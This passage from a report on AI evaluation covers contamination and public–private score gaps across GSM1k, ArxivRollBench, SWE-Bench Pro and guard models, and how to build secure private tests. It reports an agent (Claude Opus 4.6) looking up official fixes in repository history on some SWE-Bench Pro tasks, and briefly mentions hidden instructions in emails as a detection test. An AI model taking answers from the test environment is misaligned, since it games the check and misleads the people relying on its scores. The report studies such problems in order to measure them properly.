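Fine-tuning added 11.5 points to the small model's score and 13.8 to the large one's. Having six times as many parameters added at most 2.7 points, possibly because both gpt-oss models use only a small part of their parameters at each step. The small fine-tuned model matched gpt-5-thinking, then OpenAI's strongest general model, which scored 43.2%. The test used OpenAI's own policies and labels, and fine-tuning may have taught the models how OpenAI interprets such policies. A company that interprets them differently might see a smaller gain.

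Kazemi Rad and colleagues independently compared the same two models. On the five public benchmarks, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at its lowest reasoning setting beat gpt-oss-20b by 3.5 points. On the researchers' new policies, it led by only 0.8 points.

Size had a larger effect in other comparisons. *RewardBench 2* trained its own reward models, which scored 72.8 with 8 billion parameters and 76.1 with 70 billion. But the starting model made more difference than that in two Skywork models of the same generation, each with about 8 billion parameters. The one built on Llama scored 84.1 and the one built on Qwen scored 78.4. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested 14 guard models on 79,331 items. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen's guard model had the highest detection rate, 84%, ahead of models with 12 and 20 billion parameters. However, the items came from public datasets, and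 another Qwen guard model did far worse on Young's new prompts than on public ones.

BOSS offers a rare comparison of models that differ in the breadth of their training. T5-3B and T0-3B are the same size, but T0 is T5 with further training on dozens of tasks phrased as instructions. These included sentiment and finding answers in a passage, but not toxicity or natural language inference. With only an instruction, T0 beat T5 on the unfamiliar datasets by an average of 13 points for sentiment and 27 for finding answers, but by about 1 point for each of the other two tasks. Broad training helped most when it had included similar tasks. This may also explain a general model's good score on "unseen" data, but few outsiders know enough about its training data to check.

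The same benchmark shows that fine-tuning on one dataset need not lower a model's scores on others. Yuan and colleagues tested T5-3B with only an instruction and after full fine-tuning on the familiar dataset.

| Task | Prompted T5-3B, unfamiliar data | Fine-tuned T5-3B, unfamiliar data | Prompted GPT-3.5, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 35.2 | 58.7 | 73.3 |
| Toxic comments | 53.6 | 64.8 | 68.7 |
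| Natural language inference | 39.0 | 51.9 | 48.9 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 17.9 | 52.9 | 54.2 |

Fine-tuning improved T5-3B on unfamiliar data for all four tasks, and on natural language inference it overtook GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning also narrowed GPT-3.5's lead on the other three tasks, so the lead that remained must come from its size or its broader training. However, fine-tuning can do more harm to a strong general model than to T5-3B, which was already poor at following instructions. The Qwen model that Dobrovolskyi fine-tuned to sort documents had classified every medical transcription correctly beforehand, and got 18% of them wrong afterwards. In the discussion of *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, one researcher also reported that general models prompted with a few examples did significantly better than specialised guard models of about the same size, even after allowing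 for false alarms.

Performance on unseen data also depends on what the fine-tuning teaches. AdaGuard's training on many policies raised its F1 on held-out policies from 74.8 to 80.1, counting each policy separately. The first stage, in which the model imitated finished examples, added less than 2 points and cut the share of policies it reasoned about from 22% to 0.4%. The second stage, which rewarded correct verdicts and well-chosen reasoning, added the rest of the gain and raised that share to 32%.

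More reasoning does not reliably improve a verdict. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues raised gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's reasoning setting from low to high, its F1 fell from 91.2 to 82.8 on the public benchmarks and from 86.7 to 77.7 on the new policies, while the time per input rose from 8 seconds to 63. Reasoning barely changed DynaGuard's scores. Reasoning about every case raised AdaGuard's scores by 0.2 points on the public benchmarks and 1.6 on the new policies, but took more than four times as long.

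These averages combine cases where reasoning is useful with many where it is not. Kazemi Rad and colleagues counted a case as hard if three other models tended to disagree about it. Before the second stage of training, reasoning raised F1 on hard cases by 7 to 9 points and made little difference to easy ones. But by the end of training, it corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where AdaGuard used it and overturned a right one in about 17%. About one in seven cases in the training data was hard. At that proportion, an 8-point gain on hard cases would raise the overall score by little more than a point, so a benchmark made up mostly of easy cases will show almost no benefit from reasoning.

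## The public–private gap in general language models

General language models also score lower on some private tests than on public ones. The gap ranges from zero to more than 15 points. It is harder to interpret than a small classifier's gap because few people outside the developer know what data the model was trained on.

### A matched fresh set for arithmetic

In 2024, GSM8k, OpenAI's public collection of grade-school word problems, was a standard test of mathematical reasoning. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da et al., 2024) examined whether models' scores on it were inflated. The team, at Scale AI, a company that produces data for training and testing models, built GSM1k, a new set of 1,205 problems matched to GSM8k.

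Paid annotators each saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones with the same number of steps, without using language models. Other annotators then solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded a problem if the two answers differed. Finally, the team removed problems until the remaining answers were about as large as those in GSM8k.

GSM1k problems look much like GSM8k problems. When 19 other annotators tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The evidence that the two sets are equally difficult is weaker. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems or 4.07 GSM8k problems. With only 14 annotators, that difference has a margin of error of about 0.8 problems, so the check could have missed a moderate difference in difficulty. GSM1k is probably the easier set, because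 the team discarded problems that people disagreed about, and people disagree more often about hard problems. If so, the score drops reported below are slightly too small.

The averages in the table come from the paper's results for individual models. A negative number means that the models did better on GSM1k.

| Model family | Models tested | Average drop, standard prompt (points) | Average drop, second prompt (points) |
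|---|---|---|---|
| Phi (Microsoft) | 6 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Llama 2 and 3 | 7 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | 0.1 | −1.2 |
| Gemini | 4 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| Claude | 4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Zhang and colleagues found that the Phi and Mistral families did better on GSM8k than on GSM1k at almost every size and version. Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, 8.0 points, from 43.7% to 35.7%. Models with large drops could still solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but answered half of GSM1k correctly.

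The size of a drop depended on the prompt. The standard prompt included five worked examples from GSM8k's training set, while the second used examples from elsewhere and asked for the answer in a slightly different form. With the standard prompt, 17 of the 63 models had a drop larger than chance would usually produce, but only five of those 17 had one with the second prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3. The differences between families are therefore better evidence than any single model's result.

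### Why the strongest models lost so little

GPT-4o scored 93.1% on GSM8k and 92.9% on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues suggest two explanations for such small drops. The developers of the strongest models may have kept test items out of the training data more carefully, or these models may reason well enough to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

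A leak also raises a high score less, because leaked answers help only on items the model would otherwise get wrong. Suppose a fifth of GSM8k had leaked to both Phi-2 and GPT-4o, and both recalled every leaked answer. Phi-2, which solves about 50% of new problems, would gain 10 points. GPT-4o would gain only 1.4 points, less than the 2-point margin of error on its drop. GSM1k therefore cannot show that GPT-4o's training data were free of GSM8k answers, though it does show that the model can do grade-school arithmetic.

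To look for memorisation more directly, the team measured how probable each model found the text of GSM8k's test items. For an item of *c* characters, the measure is

(1/*c*) × Σ log *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>i−1</sub>)

where *x*<sub>i</sub> is the *i*-th token (a word or part of a word) and *p* is the probability that the model assigns to it after reading the tokens before it. Dividing by the number of characters makes models that split text differently comparable. Models that found the test items more probable tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly.

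The correlation is modest, and some models depart from it widely. Of all the models, the base version of Mixtral-8x22B assigned the test items the lowest probability and the chat version assigned them the highest, yet their drops were similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. The Llemma models assigned the items high probability but had hardly any drop. Llemma's developers had published the training data and found a few GSM8k problems in it.

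Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model trained further on mathematics, is the opposite case. It lost more than 7 points with either prompt but did not assign the test items especially high probability. Its developers had used a reward model trained on synthetic data to grade its reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model passed on information about the correct solutions. They also suggest that some developers collect training data resembling a benchmark, or choose the version of a model that scores best on it. Any of these could raise a model's public score without a test item being in its training data.

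### Private questions from new papers

GSM1k took human labour and about $180,000 to make. ArxivRollBench instead generates its private questions automatically, as Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, describe. Every six months, software takes passages from papers recently posted on the research platform arXiv, in eight fields from biology to finance. It turns each passage into a multiple-choice question of one of three kinds:

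- putting shuffled sentences back in order;
- choosing which sentences fill the gaps in a passage;
- picking the sentence that comes next, with similar sentences from the same paper as the wrong options.

After one round of testing, the researchers publish the questions so that others can check the results, and write new ones for the next round.

They compare each model's score on these questions with its score on public tests, mainly MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which consist of exam questions. For a public score *p* and a private score *q* in the same field, the measure of overestimation is

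2(*p* − *q*) / (*p* + *q*)

This ratio is the gap between the public and private scores divided by their average. The full measure averages the ratio over the fields and adds a similar term for tests that have no counterpart. Published values for 14 models range from 0.48 to 1.41, and Liang and colleagues report the highest for the Qwen and Phi families. They interpret the measure as the extent to which contamination and one-sided training have inflated the public scores.

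That interpretation is doubtful because the public and private tests use different tasks. Someone who knows a lot of economics may still be poor at reordering shuffled sentences from an economics paper. A model with no unfair advantage on the exam questions that scored 80% on them and 40% on the sentence questions would still have an overestimation of 0.67, well within the published range. ArxivRollBench has no matched fresh set, so its measure includes any difference in difficulty between the public and private tests.

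The format of the answers distorts the results further. Models had at most 50 tokens to answer, and the software accepted only exact matches. On the questions about the next sentence, where guessing would give 25%, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 3% to 6% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 34% to 39%. A score that far below chance suggests that the software could not read most of the larger model's answers. Such failures increase the apparent overestimation. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 13.4% overall on the 2025 questions. With a public score of 80%, that private score gives an overestimation of 1.43, whereas a private score of 30% would give 0.91.

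Models that reason before answering did worst. On the 2025 questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 44.3%. The main score for the 2026 release excludes questions for which a model returned no answer. Kimi K2.6 leads that ranking with 70.8%, but it answered only 8% of the questions. Among models that answered nearly all the questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 55.2%, GPT-5.5 54.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 53.4%.

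The benchmark is more useful for ranking models than for measuring overestimation. Model rankings on the three kinds of question correlated with Chatbot Arena rankings at 0.61 to 0.76. A format failure can still put a strong model near the bottom.

### Public and private code

OpenAI recommended the programming test SWE-Bench Pro but later withdrew its support. The test has 731 public tasks from open-source projects and 276 private tasks from start-ups' code (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). Scale AI runs the test and publishes results for both sets.

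The public scores below come from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* results page, which also gives the private scores of the two oldest models. The other private scores come from Morph, which sells tools for programming agents and copied the scores from Scale's private leaderboard in September 2026. The margins of error for the drops are this report's own calculations.

| Model | Public tasks solved (%) | Private tasks solved (%) | Drop (points) |
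|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5 | 51.5 | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 43.4 | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0 | 44.7 | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9 | 47.1 | 4.8 ± 7.1 |
| GPT-5 | 23.1 | 14.9 | 8.2 ± 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 4.9 ± 5.4 |

All six models did worse on the private code, though chance alone could explain the two Claude models' drops. GPT-5.4 ranked second on the public tasks but fell behind Claude Opus 4.6 and Muse Spark on the private ones. The differences between those three private scores are within the margin of error, so the new order may be due to chance.

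These are the newest models with comparable scores on both sets. Developers have reported higher public scores for later models, including 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, but they used their own software to run the agent. Differences in how the test is run can change scores a great deal. Scale's page gives two public scores for GPT-5, 23.1% and 41.8%, apparently because the later run allowed more steps and spending. Comparing the later score with the private score of 14.9% would give a drop of 27 points instead of 8.

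Scale Labs takes the lower private scores as a more realistic measure of how well the models generalise, but the scores may be lower because the private code is harder. Difficulty varies widely across the benchmark. On some projects every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while on others some models solved more than half. Models also tended to do better in Go and Python than in JavaScript and TypeScript. The 276 private tasks come from only 18 codebases, so a few difficult codebases could lower the average considerably, and the true margins of error are wider than those in the table.

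Company code may also depend on in-house tools and conventions that no public document explains. A model trained on an open-source project's manual, or on years of discussion about the project, has an advantage on tasks from that project even if the test task was not in its training data. A lower score on company code may therefore reflect missing background knowledge, which would also hinder a new employee, rather than an inflated public score.

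Agents could find some official fixes during the public test because the test environments included each project's full version history. Morph cites a report from March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 looked up fixes this way on 21% of 100 tasks when it ran in mini-swe-agent, the software behind the first four rows of the table. If an agent would otherwise have solved half of those tasks, looking up the answers would add about 10 points to its score. The software's maintainers closed the loophole that month, but Scale has not said which version produced its results. If the private environments had the same flaw, both scores would have been raised and the drop between them would be much the same. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a scientific model, reports altering the official environment before the test so that the agent could not find the answers this way.

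Scale could narrow down the causes with a third set of 858 tasks, which it keeps to test for overfitting. These tasks are built like the public ones but come from different open-source projects. A model that did well on the public tasks and badly on these would probably have trained on the published tasks or been tuned to them. If it did equally well on both, the drop on company code would have to come from something else. Scale does not plan to put the results from this third set on its public leaderboard.

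Even this third set is only partly unseen. Scale has not published the tasks, but the projects are open source, so their code and the official fixes may be in a model's training data. Scale chose projects whose licences discourage companies from training on them, which makes this less likely.

### What "unseen" can mean

The developers of a small classifier can list its training data. Fomin left the Mosscap password game out of a probe's training set, so every Mosscap message was new to the probe. But Meta may have included some of those messages in the vast amount of text it used to train the underlying language model. The same uncertainty affects any classifier built on a general model. It affects a prompted general model most, because that model has no separate, smaller training set to inspect.

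Choosing test material by date gives only limited protection against a model having trained on it. ArxivRollBench relies on papers too recent for a model to have trained on, but its first set of questions used papers posted between April and September 2024. Models released in 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4, were tested on these questions and may have trained on the papers. The multiple-choice questions would still be new to them, but a model that had memorised a paper could put its sentences in order without following the argument.

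Testing can also expose private items. To test models that run only on a developer's servers, Scale had to send the GSM1k problems to those servers. Zhang and colleagues thought that developers typically do not train on such data, but they kept a few finished problems out of the test. If a later model did much better on the problems already sent than on those held back, the sent problems had probably leaked. ArxivRollBench avoids this risk by using each set of questions only once.

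Even a new item that nobody has leaked may closely resemble a model's training data. Suppose a company writes 500 customer emails that nobody else has seen, hides instructions for an AI assistant in half of them, and asks a general model to identify that half. The model's training data probably includes many customer emails, along with articles that describe this kind of attack and give examples. For a specialised classifier trained on forum posts, the same emails would be a new kind of text. If the general model's score dropped less than the classifier's between the public and private tests, the difference would partly reflect how much more text the general model was trained on.

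This also complicates measures such as effective robustness, which depend on knowing which data are familiar to a model and which are new. That is clear for a classifier trained on one dataset, but a general model may be more familiar with the supposedly new dataset than with the supposedly familiar one.

### Practising the kind of question

A developer can also prepare a model for a test without training it on the test items, by using many other questions of the same kind. This is as legitimate as a student doing exercises before an exam, but it makes the score harder to interpret, because a model trained on arithmetic word problems may do well on them without being better at mathematics in general.

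Popular benchmarks give developers a reason to do this. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how benchmarks can dominate the whole field's behaviour. The article interviews Moritz Hardt, who helped develop the reusable holdout and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

A fresh test set matched to the public one cannot reveal training that also improves scores on new questions of the same kind. If two hypothetical models had equal general ability but one had been trained on extra word problems, that model could score higher on both the public and the fresh word problems, with no gap between its two scores.

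| Invented model | Public word problems (%) | Matched fresh word problems (%) | Unfamiliar mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With practice | 85 | 84 | 60 |
| Without practice | 70 | 70 | 60 |

Neither model has much of a gap between the public and fresh word problems, and the first is better at them, so it is the better choice for somebody who needs word problems solved. But its 15-point lead doesn't reflect greater mathematical ability, and a reader could see this only from the last column. Guard models can have the same problem. Practice on thousands of public jailbreaks may improve detection of new jailbreaks in the same style without improving detection of other attacks.

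Liang and colleagues tried to measure one-sided training by how much a model's private scores varied across the eight fields. The spread was only 0.2 to 1.3 points for the 14 models. This is weak evidence of balanced training, because the questions in every field test the same skill, which is the ability to follow the order of a text. A model trained heavily on physics and hardly at all on economics might do equally well in both.

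### Breadth and generalisation

A large drop in score from the public test to a well-matched fresh one is good evidence that the public score is inflated. If the drop is small, the model may have learned a rule that works on unfamiliar data, or its training data may have been so broad that little in the new test was unfamiliar.

Two general models that detect phishing emails could get the same score on a private test and still perform differently in a new language. Suppose both score 90% on a private set of new Finnish emails. The first was trained on thousands of examples in each of 40 languages, including Finnish. The second was trained on examples in only five languages, not including Finnish, but learned what phishing emails have in common. In a language in which neither has seen a phishing email, the first might fall to 60% while the second stays near 90%.

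The same doubt applies to the earlier comparisons between specialised classifiers and prompted models. The medical transcriptions in Dobrovolskyi's test came from a public collection, so the commercial models that classified them all correctly may have been trained on them or on many similar documents. The models may equally have succeeded through a general ability to recognise medical records.

The distinction between broad training data and deeper ability may not matter for ordinary use. A company whose customers write much as other people do online can benefit as much from the first as from the second. The distinction matters more to a company that wants protection against a kind of attack nobody has yet described, because the training data cannot include examples of it.

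## How to run a private test and tell the causes of a gap apart

Two models can lose the same number of points between a public and a private test for different reasons. A tester who can write new items can tell these reasons apart by comparing each model's scores on four sets of items.

### A test with four cells

The four sets differ in whether their items are published and whether they follow the public test set's recipe or come from a new source. In the invented example below, the recipe is to collect prompts to a general chatbot, and the new source is bank customer service. Half the messages in every set are harmful, and the scores are accuracies.

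| Items | Specialised classifier (%) | Prompted general model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public recipe, published | 95 | 90 |
| Public recipe, unpublished | 81 | 88 |
| New source, published | 76 | 80 |
| New source, unpublished | 75 | 70 |

Both models score 20 points lower on the unpublished bank messages than on the public test set. Unpublished items made with the public recipe serve as a matched fresh set, so each gap again divides into two parts. Contamination and tuning account for 14 points of the classifier's gap, and the new source accounts for the other 6. For the general model, the figures are 2 and 18. The classifier's public score is badly inflated, but it performs fairly well on bank messages. The general model's public score is sound, and its users should check whether the prompt leaves out something about the banks' policies.

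The published bank messages show what can go wrong when a tester has only public data. On published items alone, the classifier drops 19 points between the two sources and the general model drops 10, so the general model looks more robust. On unpublished items the order is reversed. In general,

drop on published items = drop on unpublished items + inflation on the public recipe − inflation on the new source

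For the general model, this is 18 + 2 − 10, or 10 points. It had apparently been trained on the published bank messages, which hid almost half of its real drop. This error can also affect comparisons such as BOSS.

The creator of a new benchmark can match the public and private test sets by writing one pool of items, splitting it at random, publishing one half and keeping the other private. If a later model does better on the published half by more than chance would explain, publication is the cause. Reproducing another team's method years later to build a matching test set is much harder, as the dispute over ImageNetV2 showed.

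*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) tested models on four new test sets for SQuAD, a public set of questions about Wikipedia passages. One new set was drawn from Wikipedia by the original procedure, and the other three used New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. The paper found no evidence that developers had overfitted to the old test set, but the models' scores fell on the three new sources, much more on some than on others. People did about equally well on all four new sets, while the models did much worse on two of them, so harder questions are unlikely to explain those two drops.

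### Checks that make the cells comparable

The comparison is valid only if the four cells differ in nothing but publication and source. All four should have the same share of harmful items, because accuracy depends on that share. If the new source contains too few harmful messages for this, the tester can compare detection rates and false positive rates separately.

Before scoring any of the cells, the tester should fix the threshold on a separate batch of data and, for a prompted model, settle the prompt and the rules for reading the answers. Reporting AUC as well shows whether a drop comes from the order of the scores or only from the threshold.

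Wrong labels can create a gap by themselves. Suppose a classifier gives the right one of two labels 95% of the time, and a share *e* of the official labels is wrong at random. Its measured accuracy is

0.95 × (1 − *e*) + 0.05 × *e*

because it gets credit for a wrong answer when the official label is wrong too. With 2% wrong labels it scores 93.2%, and with 8% it scores 87.8%, a gap of 5.4 points for a classifier that is equally good on both sets. To prevent this, the tester can shuffle the items from all four cells together and ask the same people to label them again under one written policy, without showing them where an item came from or what its old label was.

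People can also measure difficulty by doing the task under a time limit, as annotators did for GSM1k. If they do equally well on two sets, the sets are probably about equally hard. This check isn't conclusive, because a message full of spelling mistakes may be easy for a person and hard for a model.

Models that finished training before anyone published the items provide another check. Suppose such a model scores 78% on the published items and 75% on the unpublished items of the same recipe. It cannot have trained on either set, so the 3 points come from chance or from the items themselves. The estimate of contamination and tuning for the classifier in the example then falls from 14 points to 11:

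(95 − 81) − (78 − 75) = 11

The subtraction is valid only if harder items lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful if one model is much weaker. A good control should therefore score close to the tested model, but an old general model rarely scores close to a new one. For a small classifier, the tester can train a control on data that exclude the benchmark, much as in LODO.

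### How many items each cell needs

To detect a fall in accuracy from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each of the two sets needs roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

items. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, which means that the test will report a difference 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real fall of this size. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 items per set. A fall from 90% to 80% takes only about 200, but a fall from 90% to 88% takes about 3,800.

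If the tester compares detection rates, these numbers count only harmful items, so a set in which half the messages are harmful needs about 1,360 messages in total. Young compared 145 new prompts with 1,300 public ones. A test of that size can reliably detect only falls of about 9.5 points or more from 90%.

The tester needs more items if they come in families with a common style, as Young's did. For families of *m* items, the tester should multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between a model's results within a family, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). With families of ten and a *ρ* of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and the 680 items become about 1,900. A test made of many small families therefore needs fewer items than one made of a few large families.

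Showing that one model's gap is 5 points wider than another's takes about twice as many items as showing that a 5-point gap exists, because four scores contribute chance error instead of two. It takes fewer if the two models tend to miss the same items.

### How testers keep items private

Test items are safest on a hidden server. Developers hand over their model, and the tester runs it on data that never leave the tester's machines. The American standards agency NIST offers this service through its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, to which developers can volunteer models. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) describes the same practice in NIST's face recognition tests, whose data the agency often keeps secret even after a test has ended. If a guard model is free to download, anyone can test it on private data without the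 developer's help.

Companies that sell access to a model rarely give outsiders its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside tester that has received a leading model's weights in order to protect a benchmark. Most testers instead send their items through the company's interface, where the company can see them. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the American college admission test. A student can memorise only a little of the SAT, but an AI company receives every benchmark question in full and could store them all. The company doesn't receive the labels, but its staff could easily add them. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce the risk, but the tester can't check whether items accidentally end up in later training data.

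Replacing test items regularly limits the damage from exposure. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, object that this takes a lot of work and makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. A tester could link the rounds by reusing a small core of secret items, but would have to protect that core for years.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

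In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot meant to protect both the test items and the model's weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind for a leading commercial model. Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an institute for independent AI testing, used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts came from a reserve that nobody had run on any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore.

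The tests took place in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory with keys that no software can read. The manufacturer also builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Outsiders can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one they expect, a procedure called attestation. Trask and colleagues describe how two parties who don't trust each other can use an enclave together:

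1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only privilege is that it can switch the enclave off.
2. Both parties request the signed fingerprint and check it.
3. The company uploads its model and the code that runs it, and the tester uploads the prompts and any code for analysing the answers. Either party can black out secret parts of its code, but those parts may call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
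4. Each party reads what it can of the other's code and approves it.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand.

The pilot used PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, to manage these steps. The table shows who could see what, according to Trask and colleagues and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

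| Party | Could see | Could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Its own model and code | The prompts and the model's answers |
| AVERI and Singapore's institute | Their prompts and the model's answers | The weights |
| Google Cloud, which ran the hardware | Encrypted memory and disks | Their contents |

AVERI's staff could still leak the prompts, because they decrypted them and graded the answers. So could the outside suppliers who wrote the AILuminate prompts under non-disclosure agreements.

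Using an enclave also requires some trust, because it protects its users only as long as the cloud operator and the chip maker do not conspire against them. In the pilot, Google both operated the cloud and owned the model. Its services also signed and verified the attestation report, which, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge, requires more trust in Google. Some of Gemini's code used proprietary functions, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or restrict it to the approved list, but accepted the arrangement. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system but cannot rebuild an identical copy, because that requires private signing keys.

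Even perfect attestation proves only that the expected software is running, not that it is free of flaws or back doors, according to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024). The tester also has to trust that the uploaded model is the one the company sells. Customers who use a model through an interface cannot check which weights produced their answers.

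Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot is evidence that two organisations can run such a test, but it doesn't indicate the size of any gap. To measure contamination, AVERI would also have to run published prompts of the same kind. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work. The main obstacles are legal agreements and code review, and larger models will need many chips linked by encrypted connections. An earlier trial in 2024 by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only public material (the old model GPT-2 and five items from a biology dataset). A related system is already available for medical AI. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that developers can test models on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code.

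### Whether private benchmarks last longer

A test that never leaks can still stop being useful if all the best models get nearly the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined this in 60 text benchmarks for language models, 56 public and 4 private. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest any model seems able to reach.

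Their index compares the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best score *s*₅ on a benchmark with *n* items:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √( (*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n* )

saturation = exp(−*R*²)

The denominator of *R* is a rough measure of chance error, so the index approaches 1 when the differences among the top five models are much smaller than that error. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The chance error is 3.4 points, which gives an *R* of 0.30 and an index of 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

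That count depends on an unusual choice in the formula. The standard calculation of chance error divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √*n* so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. Dividing by *n* would reduce the chance error on MATH-500 to 0.7 points and the index to 0.14, which they class as low. When they made this change for all the benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same class, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The index also does not measure how high the scores are. LiveBench, which replaces its questions regularly, had an index of 0.99 although the best models scored only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation rather than a completed task.

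Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark creators not to rely on secrecy alone. The evidence is thin because there were only four private benchmarks. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the difference would not have been significant at the 5% level, because when 29 of 60 benchmarks are saturated, four chosen at random will include no saturated one about 6% of the time. Comparing the index values instead of the counts may be slightly more sensitive. The data also cover only one point in time, so they don't show how fast the benchmarks became saturated.

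The finding is even weaker evidence about contamination. Models can saturate a secret test by becoming good at the task. A leak that raises the scores of all five top models by about the same amount barely changes the spread between them, so it may not show up in the index. Private benchmarks could therefore saturate as fast as public ones and still give scores much less inflated by contamination. Only a comparison of published and unpublished items made the same way would show whether private scores are less inflated, and the study did not include one.

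Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger test sets, regular updates or rotating hidden subsets, and having a benchmark's creators set rules in advance for retiring it. This advice applies to private tests too. They found that benchmarks with more items were less saturated, though this follows partly from the saturation formula, in which more items mean less chance error.

### The case for openness

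Outsiders cannot check a secret test. OpenAI found the broken tasks in Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro because it could read the public tasks, and Volkov and colleagues could correct ImageNet's labels for the same reason. Nobody outside Scale can check the tests or difficulty of its private tasks this way.

The owner of a hidden test may also have an interest in the result. Truong and colleagues warn that a company that runs a benchmark while selling access or advice could quietly shape it to favour its clients. Scale AI, for example, sells training data and ranks models on private leaderboards. This does not mean that its rankings are biased, but readers cannot rule it out.

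Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private, including its questions, answers and scoring rules, but publishing what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They take the SAT as their model, because the College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They also draw on economic theory to argue that some secrecy improves developers' behaviour, because a developer who doesn't know how much each measure will count has to work on all of them.

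A published design does not reveal wrong labels, so the owner could also let an independent auditor relabel a random sample in confidence. If the auditor checks 100 items and finds no errors, the share of wrong labels in the whole set is probably below 3%. The owner could also publish a digital fingerprint of the test set before any model takes it, so that an auditor could later confirm that nobody had removed inconvenient items. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to share enough for others to understand and trust their results.

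Ganhotra proposes a rule for coding benchmarks, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, every score should come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what its creators did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If one part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, developers should report a separate score for it. OpenAI's audits of the two SWE-bench tests fell short of this because OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task, so other developers cannot work out their scores on the sound tasks alone.

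Ganhotra wants the same rule for the internal benchmarks that companies quote when they release a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on its own Expert-SWE benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing the tasks or how it had checked them. The proposed record doesn't require a company to publish test items, so a private benchmark could have an audit trail too. For a guard model, a useful record would also list the training datasets, the threshold and the instruction template.

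### Public tests that models cannot learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues want to publish tests in a form that models can answer but not learn from, so that testers don't have to choose between openness and secrecy. They call these tests contamination-resistant datasets.

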